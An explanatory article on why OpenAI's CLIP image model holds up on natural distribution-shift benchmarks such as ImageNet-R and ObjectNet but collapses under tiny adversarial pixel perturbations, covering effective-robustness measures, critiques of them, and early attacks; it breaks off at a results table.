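# Why CLIP Resists Natural Distribution Shift but Fails Under Adversarial Perturbation

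## CLIP and the two tests of robustness

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of computer vision models that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions and released in 2021. One of the larger CLIP models correctly names the object in 87.9% of the pictures in ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other depictions. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) changed each pixel value in such pictures by at most 2/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

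Both numbers measure robustness, or how well a model's accuracy holds up when the test images differ from those it learned from. Researchers test robustness to natural distribution shift by collecting new images of an unfamiliar kind and measuring the model's accuracy on them. For adversarial robustness, they start with an existing image and search for a small change that makes the model fail. They usually build both tests on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million labelled images for training and 50,000 for validation. They usually compare CLIP with classifiers trained on those labels.

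### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on captions instead of the fixed list of class labels used to train an ImageNet classifier. They gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 terms, and took at most 20,000 pairs per term to keep the subjects roughly balanced.

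CLIP's developers first trained a model to predict the words of each caption from its image. It learned slowly because the text people put beside pictures varies so much. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption. With a simple text model, this change alone made learning ImageNet classes about four times as efficient.

CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder is either a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which processes the image as a grid of patches. The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture used in modern language models. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, which a learned matrix maps to an embedding, a vector in a space that images and texts share. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the dot product of two embeddings equals their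 cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

Take a batch of $N$ pairs. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, let $v_j$ be the embedding of caption $j$, and let $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ be their similarity. These similarities fill an $N \times N$ grid, with the $N$ true pairs on the diagonal and $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs everywhere else. Training adjusts both encoders to minimise

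$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].
$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, among all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$, among all the images in the batch. The loss is symmetric because it treats the two directions alike. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07. It is kept at or above 0.01 so that the loss never multiplies a similarity by more than 100.

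Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to match each image to its own caption rather than any of 32,767 wrong ones. A model that gave every pair the same similarity would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, or about 10.4, and the loss approaches zero as the similarity of the true pairs rises far above that of the mismatched ones. They trained both encoders from scratch for 32 passes through the dataset, and the only image augmentation was a random square crop.

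The team trained five ResNets and three Vision Transformers in this way. The largest Vision Transformer, ViT-L/14, took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. The ImageNet-R figures above come from this model.

### Classifying without training on the task

This procedure does not give CLIP a list of classes. To use CLIP as a classifier, the user writes the possible classes as text, and the model chooses the one that best matches the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model sees no labelled examples of the task. For example, the picture might be a cartoon of a dog, and the classes might be dog, wolf and sofa.

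1. Put each class name into a template, such as "A photo of a dog."
2. Run the three sentences through the text encoder, which yields three text embeddings.
3. Run the picture through the image encoder, which yields one image embedding.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each text embedding.
5. Divide by the temperature and convert the results into probabilities that sum to one. The class with the highest probability is the answer.

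With invented similarities and a temperature of 0.01, the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | Similarity | Similarity ÷ 0.01 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog. | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| A photo of a wolf. | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| A photo of a sofa. | 0.18 | 18 | 0.01% |

The predicted class is the one with the highest similarity, so the temperature changes the probabilities but not the prediction. The text embeddings do not depend on the image, so one can compute them once and reuse them for a whole test set. In effect, the text encoder produces the weights of a linear classifier, and switching to a new task requires only a new list of class names.

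The wording of the prompts matters somewhat. ImageNet has one class for the machine called a crane and another for the bird, and the word alone doesn't distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over bare class names, and that averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network trained on all 1.28 million labelled training images.

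### Test sets made of new images

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "natural distribution shift" only for test sets that consist entirely of unmodified images. Five such sets recur in work on CLIP. All share classes with ImageNet, so researchers can test CLIP and models trained on ImageNet on the same images.

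| Test set | Images | Classes | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, same collection method |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Renditions in place of photographs |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 are in ImageNet | Random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that two ResNet-50s got wrong |

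ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr that dated from a similar period and had crowd workers pick out the images that showed each class. Accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models. The size of the drop depends heavily on how many workers had to agree on an image. Models lost 11.8 points on average on the version that best matched ImageNet's own rate of agreement, but gained 2.1 on a version made of the images that workers chose most often. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) cite a later estimate that correcting for statistical biases in the set's construction shrinks the drop to 3.6 points. A low score on ImageNet-V2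 may therefore reflect the selection of harder pictures as much as any change in what they show.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs with images in other media. ImageNet's annotators were told "photos only, no painting, no drawings". For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues collected the kinds of images this rule excluded, searching mainly Flickr for class names together with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery" and "tattoo". Crowd workers and then graduate students checked the results. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 92.1% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet-R's 200 classes, but only 36.1% of the renditions.

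Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* by searching Google Images for "sketch of" each class name and removing irrelevant results by hand. Where fewer than 50 sketches of a class remained, they flipped and rotated some to reach 50. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scores about 56% on ImageNet but only 12% on the sketches. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so good results on both are not fully independent evidence.

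ObjectNet still uses photographs but changes how the objects appear in them. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly assigned instructions about where to put the object, how to turn it and where to hold the camera, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) objected that many of the scenes contain several objects, so a model can correctly name something in the picture and still be marked wrong. According to Taori and colleagues, a substantial drop remains after allowing for this.

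ImageNet-A needs more careful interpretation than the others. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded large numbers of photographs for each class and ran them through two ResNet-50s. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any of ten crops of it correctly, or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained. A further step limited how often the same confusion could occur, which left 1,452, and the team chose 80 of these by hand. They estimate that people classify about 90% of the final set correctly. DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, scored around 2%.

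A ResNet-50 thus fails on ImageNet-A by construction, and models that make similar mistakes score lower partly for the same reason. Taori and colleagues found that the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy changes sharply at the ResNet-50's level. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Radford and colleagues illustrate CLIP's robustness by comparing it with a ResNet-101, a deeper version of the filtering networks, so the ImageNet-A part of that comparison probably overstates CLIP's advantage.

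Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on all seven natural shifts in Taori and colleagues' full collection. The remaining two consist of video frames.

### How an adversarial attack works

In an adversarial test, the altered picture looks the same to people. A digital image is a list of numbers, 150,528 of them for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of most CLIP models. Each is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. An attack may change every number, but none by more than a limit ε, which researchers write as a fraction of 255. At ε = 2/255, each number can move up or down by at most two. The set of all images within this limit is called the ℓ∞ ball around the original, after the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the difference between two images by the largest change to any single number. Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes at 2/255 as "completely imperceptible" and say that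 a user paying close attention could notice them at 4/255.

For zero-shot CLIP, let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct class, $\phi$ the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the prompt for class $k$. An image $z$ is adversarial if

$$
\underset{k}{\arg\max}\ \cos\big(\phi(z), \psi(t_k)\big) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .
$$

The prompts stay fixed, and the attacker changes only the image. In the cartoon dog example, the attacker just needs to find a nearly identical picture that CLIP scores as more similar to "wolf" than to "dog".

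Most tests assume a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can compute how each pixel value affects the output. For CLIP the assumption is realistic, since OpenAI published the weights. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also built into training as a defence. It works as follows:

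1. Start from the original image or from a random point inside the ball.
2. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct class, and its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid range for an image. This is the "projection".
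5. Repeat from step 2 until the model gives a wrong answer or the allotted number of steps runs out.

Ideally, researchers would measure the share of images for which no point in the ball makes the model fail. An attack cannot establish this, because a failed search does not prove that no such point exists. Researchers instead report robust accuracy as the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This is an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. The overestimate can be large. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes a classifier of handwritten digits for which a new attack lowered the estimate by more than 22 points compared with PGD. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that most papers that propose defences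 "are quickly shown to be incorrect", and they attribute much of this to the difficulty of the evaluation.

Running several attacks helps if their results are combined image by image. If one attack succeeds on half the images and another succeeds on the other half, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true value is zero. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) recommended taking the worst result for each image before averaging. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) applied this principle in AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings. Two of them are versions of PGD that need no manual tuning, and Schlarmann and colleagues used these two on CLIP with 100 steps each.

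The doubt about upper bounds hardly matters for the original CLIP, because its upper bound is 0.0% and the true figure cannot be lower. It matters more for models trained to resist attacks, because their reported scores are well above zero and the true figures could be lower.

### Natural, synthetic and adversarial change

Synthetic corruption is a third category, between new photographs and optimised perturbations. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet validation images degraded by computer. *RobustART* (2021) lists 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression), each at five levels of severity. Taori and colleagues class both corruptions and adversarial perturbations as "synthetic", since both modify existing images. For CLIP it is more useful to separate them. A corruption follows a fixed procedure that does not depend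 on the model, so every model can be tested on the same noisy picture. An adversarial perturbation is found by searching through one particular model's errors. Recht and colleagues point out that such perturbations "have to be finely tuned", and that models withstand random changes much better.

The changes also differ in size. The corruptions in ImageNet-C are mostly easy to see, and a sketch of a dog shares almost no pixel values with a photograph of one. Natural shift has no ε, because there is no original image to measure a distance from. By this division, ImageNet-A counts as a natural shift, despite the word "adversarial" in the title of the paper that introduced it, because it is a selection of unusual but unaltered photographs.

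The scores also answer different questions. If $f$ is the classifier and $D'$ is the new source of images, accuracy under natural shift is an average over that source,

$$
\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[f(x) = y\big],
$$

whereas the quantity that an attack tries to estimate on a source $D$ requires the right answer at every point of every ball:

$$
\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(z) = y \ \text{ for all } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\big].
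$$

A researcher can run both tests on the same pictures. The two figures for ImageNet-R come from doing this, and both use renditions as the source images.

Taori and colleagues examined whether models that score well on one robustness test also score well on another, using 204 ImageNet models. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. Among models with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = 0.24). For adversarial attacks, there was almost no correlation (r = −0.05).

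Hendrycks and colleagues dispute that synthetic and natural robustness are so separate. When they trained a ResNet-50 on images distorted by computer in varied ways, its error on ImageNet-R fell from 63.9% to 53.2%. They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on these tracked those on ImageNet-C's artificial blur. But the link seems to depend on the shift, since training with the same kinds of distortion helped little when a model trained on North American shopfronts was tested on French ones.

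## How much CLIP gains under natural distribution shift

CLIP's high score on ImageNet-R, 87.9%, does not by itself measure robustness. Classifiers that do better on ImageNet usually also do better on sketches, renditions and new photographs, so the score may only reflect a better classifier overall. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy falls by 14 percentage points between the two test sets, compared with 5 for the first model.

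### Effective robustness

Effective robustness corrects for this difference in general accuracy. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on ImageNet and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted test set. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model whose ImageNet accuracy is $x$. The effective robustness of $f$ is

$$
\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).
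$$

A model with $\rho = 0$ does exactly as well under the shift as its ImageNet accuracy predicts. If a test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on those classes alone.

The baseline $\beta$ comes from 78 standard models, which learned from ImageNet's training images without any special measures to make them robust. When Taori and colleagues plotted shifted accuracy against ImageNet accuracy for these models, the points fell close to a straight line, provided that both axes used the logit scale, $\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The baseline is therefore

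$$
\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big),
$$

where expit is the inverse of logit, and a linear regression on the standard models supplies $w$ and $b$. The line explains nearly all the variation on ImageNet-V2 ($r^2 = 1.00$) and most of it on ObjectNet ($r^2 = 0.95$).

The logit scale accounts for accuracy being capped at 100%. Suppose that $w = 1$ and $b = -0.575$, values invented for illustration. The baseline then predicts that a model with 50% on ImageNet will score 36% under the shift, one with 76.2% will score 64.3%, and one with 90% will score 83.5%. The expected drop shrinks from 14 points to 6.5 as accuracy rises, so a smaller drop does not by itself show that a model is unusually robust.

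A high $\rho$ is not always useful either, because a training method could raise $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both test sets, as long as ImageNet accuracy fell far enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change a method makes to accuracy on the shifted test set.

Before CLIP, few models had much effective robustness ($\rho$) on new photographs. The best case that Taori and colleagues highlight on ImageNet-V2 was an EfficientNet-L2 trained on 300 million additional images, whose accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had a $\rho$ of −0.23 points, so a larger dataset did not guarantee a gain. Some models with extra training data did much better on renditions, with a $\rho$ of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R.

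### CLIP compared with a ResNet-101

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy. The CLIP model is a ViT-L/14 trained for one extra epoch at a higher resolution, 336 by 336 pixels, which is why its ImageNet-R score is slightly above the 87.9% given earlier.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
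| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

Because the two models have the same ImageNet accuracy, $\beta$ predicts the same shifted accuracy for both, and it cancels when one subtracts their effective robustness:

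$$
\rho(\text{CLIP}) - \rho(\text{ResNet-101}) = \mathrm{acc}_2(\text{CLIP}) - \mathrm{acc}_2(\text{ResNet-101}).
$$

ResNet-101 is a standard ImageNet model, so its $\rho$ should be near zero, and the last column approximates CLIP's $\rho$. On ImageNet-Sketch, for example, CLIP's $\rho$ is about 60.2 − 25.2 = 35.0 points. The approximation is best for ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, which use all 1,000 classes. The other sets use only some of the classes, and the two models may differ in accuracy on the ImageNet photographs of those classes. The ImageNet-A figure is the least reliable because of how that set's images were filtered.

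CLIP's gains vary greatly across test sets. They are largest where the images look least like ImageNet photographs or where the test set was built from images that ImageNet models get wrong. CLIP gains less than six points on ImageNet-V2, the closest copy of ImageNet.

Radford and colleagues also report how much CLIP narrows the "robustness gap", the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy under shift. On ImageNet-Sketch, the gap is 51.0 points for the ResNet-101 and 16.0 for CLIP, a 69% reduction. On ImageNet-V2, the reduction is 49%. Averaged across all seven natural shifts, CLIP models reduce the gap by up to 75%.

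CLIP also has an advantage on these tests because a zero-shot classifier can use whatever class names a test set has, while an ImageNet classifier is limited to its 1,000 classes. This advantage has little to do with handling unfamiliar images. For example, Youtube-BB, one of the two video test sets, has a "person" class that ImageNet lacks, so researchers have to combine an ImageNet model's predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP each test set's own class names, its accuracy rose by 26.9 points on Youtube-BB, 8.3 on the other video set and 2.3 on ObjectNet. Average effective robustness rose by 5 points, although the image encoder had not changed.

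### Fitting a classifier to ImageNet

Zero-shot CLIP never trains on ImageNet's labelled images, which Radford and colleagues suspected might explain part of its robustness. A model trained on one dataset can exploit patterns that hold only in that dataset. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, compares this to a student preparing for an exam by studying only past exams.

To test the idea, Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and replaced the classifier on top of it. In place of weights computed from class names, they fitted a logistic regression to the encoder's features, using ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years. Average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly, by about one point according to the individual results:

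| Test set | Change after fitting to ImageNet, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | +5.8 |
| Youtube-BB | +0.6 |
| ImageNet-Vid | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |

The only clear gain under shift was on ImageNet-V2, which was built by copying ImageNet's collection process. This suggests that most of what the new classifier learned was specific to images collected that way.

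Effective robustness fell much further than accuracy, because higher ImageNet accuracy raises the baseline. On the illustrative line used above, the expected ImageNet-V2 score rises from 64.3% to 76.7%. CLIP's actual score rises only from 70.1% to 75.9%, so $\rho$ drops from 5.8 points to −0.8. Radford and colleagues found that, averaged over the seven sets, the fitted model had about the same effective robustness as the best earlier ImageNet models.

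The encoder produced the same features in both cases, so CLIP's high effective robustness cannot come from the image encoder alone. It also depends on using a classifier that comes from text and has not been adjusted to ImageNet. Fitting the classifier to ImageNet improved CLIP's accuracy there but not on the renditions in ImageNet-R. The encoder still clearly contributes a great deal, because even with the fitted classifier CLIP scores about 84% on ImageNet-R and 57% on ImageNet-Sketch, against 38% and 25% for the ResNet-101.

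Radford and colleagues also fitted classifiers to between 1 and 128 labelled images per class. Effective robustness fell as the number of images grew. With 16 images per class, the fitted classifier matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust, so higher ImageNet accuracy cannot explain the difference. Even a little fitting to ImageNet seems to favour features that are less useful on other datasets. Radford and colleagues say they are not confident whether these features are spurious correlations, or whether retraining the whole network would have the same effect.

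### A baseline built on ImageNet alone

Effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy as a measure of a classifier's general ability. That is reasonable when every model has trained on ImageNet, but CLIP has not. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that the measure overstates CLIP's robustness. An ImageNet classifier has learned from pictures collected and labelled in the same way as the ImageNet test set. A model trained on other data lacks this advantage, so its ImageNet score understates its general ability. The baseline then predicts too low an accuracy for it under distribution shift, and the excess counts as robustness.

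If this is right, changing the reference test set should change which models appear more robust. Shi and colleagues trained CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr, and compared them with ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models had higher effective robustness over most of the range. The team then built a second reference set from held-out YFCC images, labelled automatically by matching captions to ImageNet class names. When they used this set as the reference for the same models and the same ImageNet-V2 images, the ImageNet models mostly had higher effective robustness.

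Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two reference sets at once, one for each source of training data. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on the first set and $y$ its accuracy on the second, the baseline becomes

$$
\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big),
$$

which replaces the line with a plane. Shi and colleagues fitted it to 107 models that had trained on ImageNet, on 15 million pairs from LAION (a public collection of captioned web images), or on mixtures of the two. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 21.6% of the variation in the models' logit-scaled scores, and the two reference accuracies together explained 98.2%.

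The LAION models' apparent advantage vanished:

| Test set | $\rho$ of LAION models, ImageNet as reference | $\rho$ with ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The figures in the first column are well below those for OpenAI's CLIP, partly because these models are much smaller and partly because Shi and colleagues fitted the single-reference line to all 107 models. The ImageNet models averaged −5.05 points relative to that line, so the two groups differed by about 11 points.

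Stronger models gave a similar result. The team downloaded LAION-trained CLIP models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, and tested them without refitting the baselines. The models' average $\rho$ fell from 22.59 points to 1.30. It fell from 38.92 to −1.31 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 39.80 to 7.49 on ImageNet-R, so the models kept some advantage on renditions.

This critique changes the accuracy one should expect from CLIP, but not the accuracy it achieves. A model that scores well on both ImageNet photographs and general web images should also do well on renditions, and CLIP does about as well as this baseline predicts. But the source of the LAION reference set probably includes drawings and paintings as well as photographs. If so, skill with renditions would raise a model's score on the reference set, and the new baseline would count that skill as expected. An average of zero may therefore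 mean that CLIP's robustness comes from its training data, not that it has none. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP* tested this possibility by varying the data and the language supervision separately.

The two-reference method also requires knowing each model's training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so nobody can apply the method directly to the original models. For those models, comparison with the ResNet-101 is still a good measure of the difference in accuracy, but a doubtful measure of any robustness beyond what one would expect from the training data.

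### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

The test sets so far are also biased in CLIP's favour because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Radford and colleagues warn that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations if its training data and the test set share them. Testing CLIP's own weaknesses would require images that break the correlations found in captioned web data.

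Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built such a test from photographs of animals. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, took four steps:

1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each of a range of ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife.
2. They removed by hand any photographs with the wrong animal, several kinds of object, damaged pixels or a poorly visible subject.
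3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph, for example as snow, grass, water or sky.
4. They ran a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION pairs, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds.

For each animal, the "easy" group contains photographs with the background on which this model did best, and the "hard" group contains those with the background on which it did worst. The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

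These differences are large partly by construction, so the results for other models are more informative. All the models below chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (selecting model) | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
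| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 81.76% | 68.18% | 13.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet do almost equally well on the easy photographs, so we can compare them as we compared CLIP and the ResNet-101 above. On the hard photographs, CLIP scores 4.7 points lower than the ViT-B/16, with none of the 35- to 51-point gain it showed on sketches and renditions.

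Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to the correlations in CounterAnimal. The conclusion holds for this dataset, but they used a CLIP model to choose the photographs, which biases the test against CLIP much as ImageNet-A's filtering biases that set against ResNets. The hard photographs also seem harder in general, since every ImageNet model loses accuracy on them, and AlexNet loses 20 points. CounterAnimal therefore gives good evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds, but weaker evidence that it relies on them more than ImageNet models do.

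The evidence is fairly clear that larger models and better-filtered data reduce the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs. Among CLIP models trained on two billion LAION pairs, the drop fell from 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.61 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest model tested. More data of the same kind did little for a given model. Going from 400 million to two billion pairs reduced ViT-B/16's drop only from 20.94 to 20.00 points. Better filtering helped more. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, a strictly filtered dataset, comes within 1.6 points of ConvNeXt-L on the hard photographs, with nearly the same accuracy on the easy ones.

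Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this reliance. They analyse a simplified CLIP with linear encoders, two classes and two features, one for the object and one for the background, and prove that the model aligns the caption with the background if the two almost always go together in training and the background signal is strong enough. The model is then wrong on at least about half of the test images where object and background disagree, no better than guessing. When parts of a picture rarely appear separately, the model cannot learn from the contrastive loss which part a caption describes.

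### Newer encoders and test sets

Later encoders have kept improving at zero-shot classification, and their developers still test robustness on the older datasets. *Perception Encoder* (2025), for instance, reports state-of-the-art zero-shot results for a single model that handles both images and video, and describes ObjectNet as a standard robustness benchmark.

High scores on such benchmarks have become harder to interpret. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that many of the tests are now familiar to models trained on the web. They searched LAION for the kinds of blur, noise and compression found in ImageNet-C and easily found similar images. They then designed six distortions that should be very rare online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. LAION-C tests whether web-trained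 models can handle images unlike those they have seen, but it does not measure natural distribution shift because the distortions are synthetic.

The test has only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. One of the 58 models was a large Vision Transformer that was trained as a CLIP model on two billion LAION pairs and then on ImageNet labels. Its accuracy was 99.8% on undistorted pictures but ranged from 88.2% to 24.6% on distorted ones, with the highest score on a checkerboard of light and dark squares and the lowest on stickers. Training on the same distortions raised the stickers score to 67.4%, which shows that the pictures still contained enough information to identify many more of the objects.

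Large drops were to be expected, because Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a Vision Transformer would do no better than chance. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and did far better on the other three. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have become better at handling unexpected images, not just that they have seen more kinds of distortion in training. Models and people still tended to make different mistakes, and the team thinks models probably get some of their correct answers from the background.

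## How small perturbations break CLIP

### The first attacks

OpenAI released CLIP in early January 2021, and within about a week Stanislav Fort had shown how easily small pixel changes fool it. In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (2021), Fort tested the model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and frog. Given only the class names as text, CLIP classified 87.37% of the test images correctly, about as well as a small ResNet trained for the task.

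Fort then picked a wrong class for a picture, computed how each pixel affected CLIP's score for that class, and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the score. The wrong class typically reached a probability above 90% in fewer than 100 steps, and the altered pictures still looked like the originals. Fort did not set a limit ε on the size of the perturbations or measure robust accuracy, so the experiment shows that these perturbations are easy to find but not how small they can be.

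Because CLIP's classes are text, Fort could also reword them after making the perturbation. An airplane image altered to match "frog" also matched "toad". Another airplane image, altered to match "deer", also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". The attack transferred much less well to such long descriptions than to synonyms.

The way CLIP compares embeddings offers a likely explanation. Let $u'$ be the embedding of a cat picture that an attacker has altered to match "dog". CLIP prefers "dog" to "cat" when

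$$
u' \cdot (v_{\text{dog}} - v_{\text{cat}}) > 0 .
$$

If the names are changed to "hound" and "kitty", the bracket becomes $v_{\text{hound}} - v_{\text{kitty}}$. The same perturbation should usually still work if this difference points in a similar direction to the original one. With long, indirect descriptions, the difference probably points in a less similar direction.

Fort concluded that CLIP associates the altered picture with the general concept of a dog, and that the attack does not depend on the wording of one label. The examples support this, but Fort gives no overall success rate for the reworded classes.

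A later experiment also suggests that successful attacks do not leave the image on a knife-edge. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added random noise $n$ to clean and adversarial images and measured how far the embedding moved relative to its length:

$$
\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|} .
$$

Random noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel value moved the embeddings of adversarial images unusually little compared with those of clean images. Only stronger noise moved the adversarial embeddings much, a pattern Xing and colleagues call "false stability". A small random change is therefore unlikely to undo the attack.

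### From 87.9% to zero

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at fixed values of ε, which Fort's experiment had not done. They used ImageNet and 13 other test sets. Seven of the results are below.

| Test set | Clean accuracy | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
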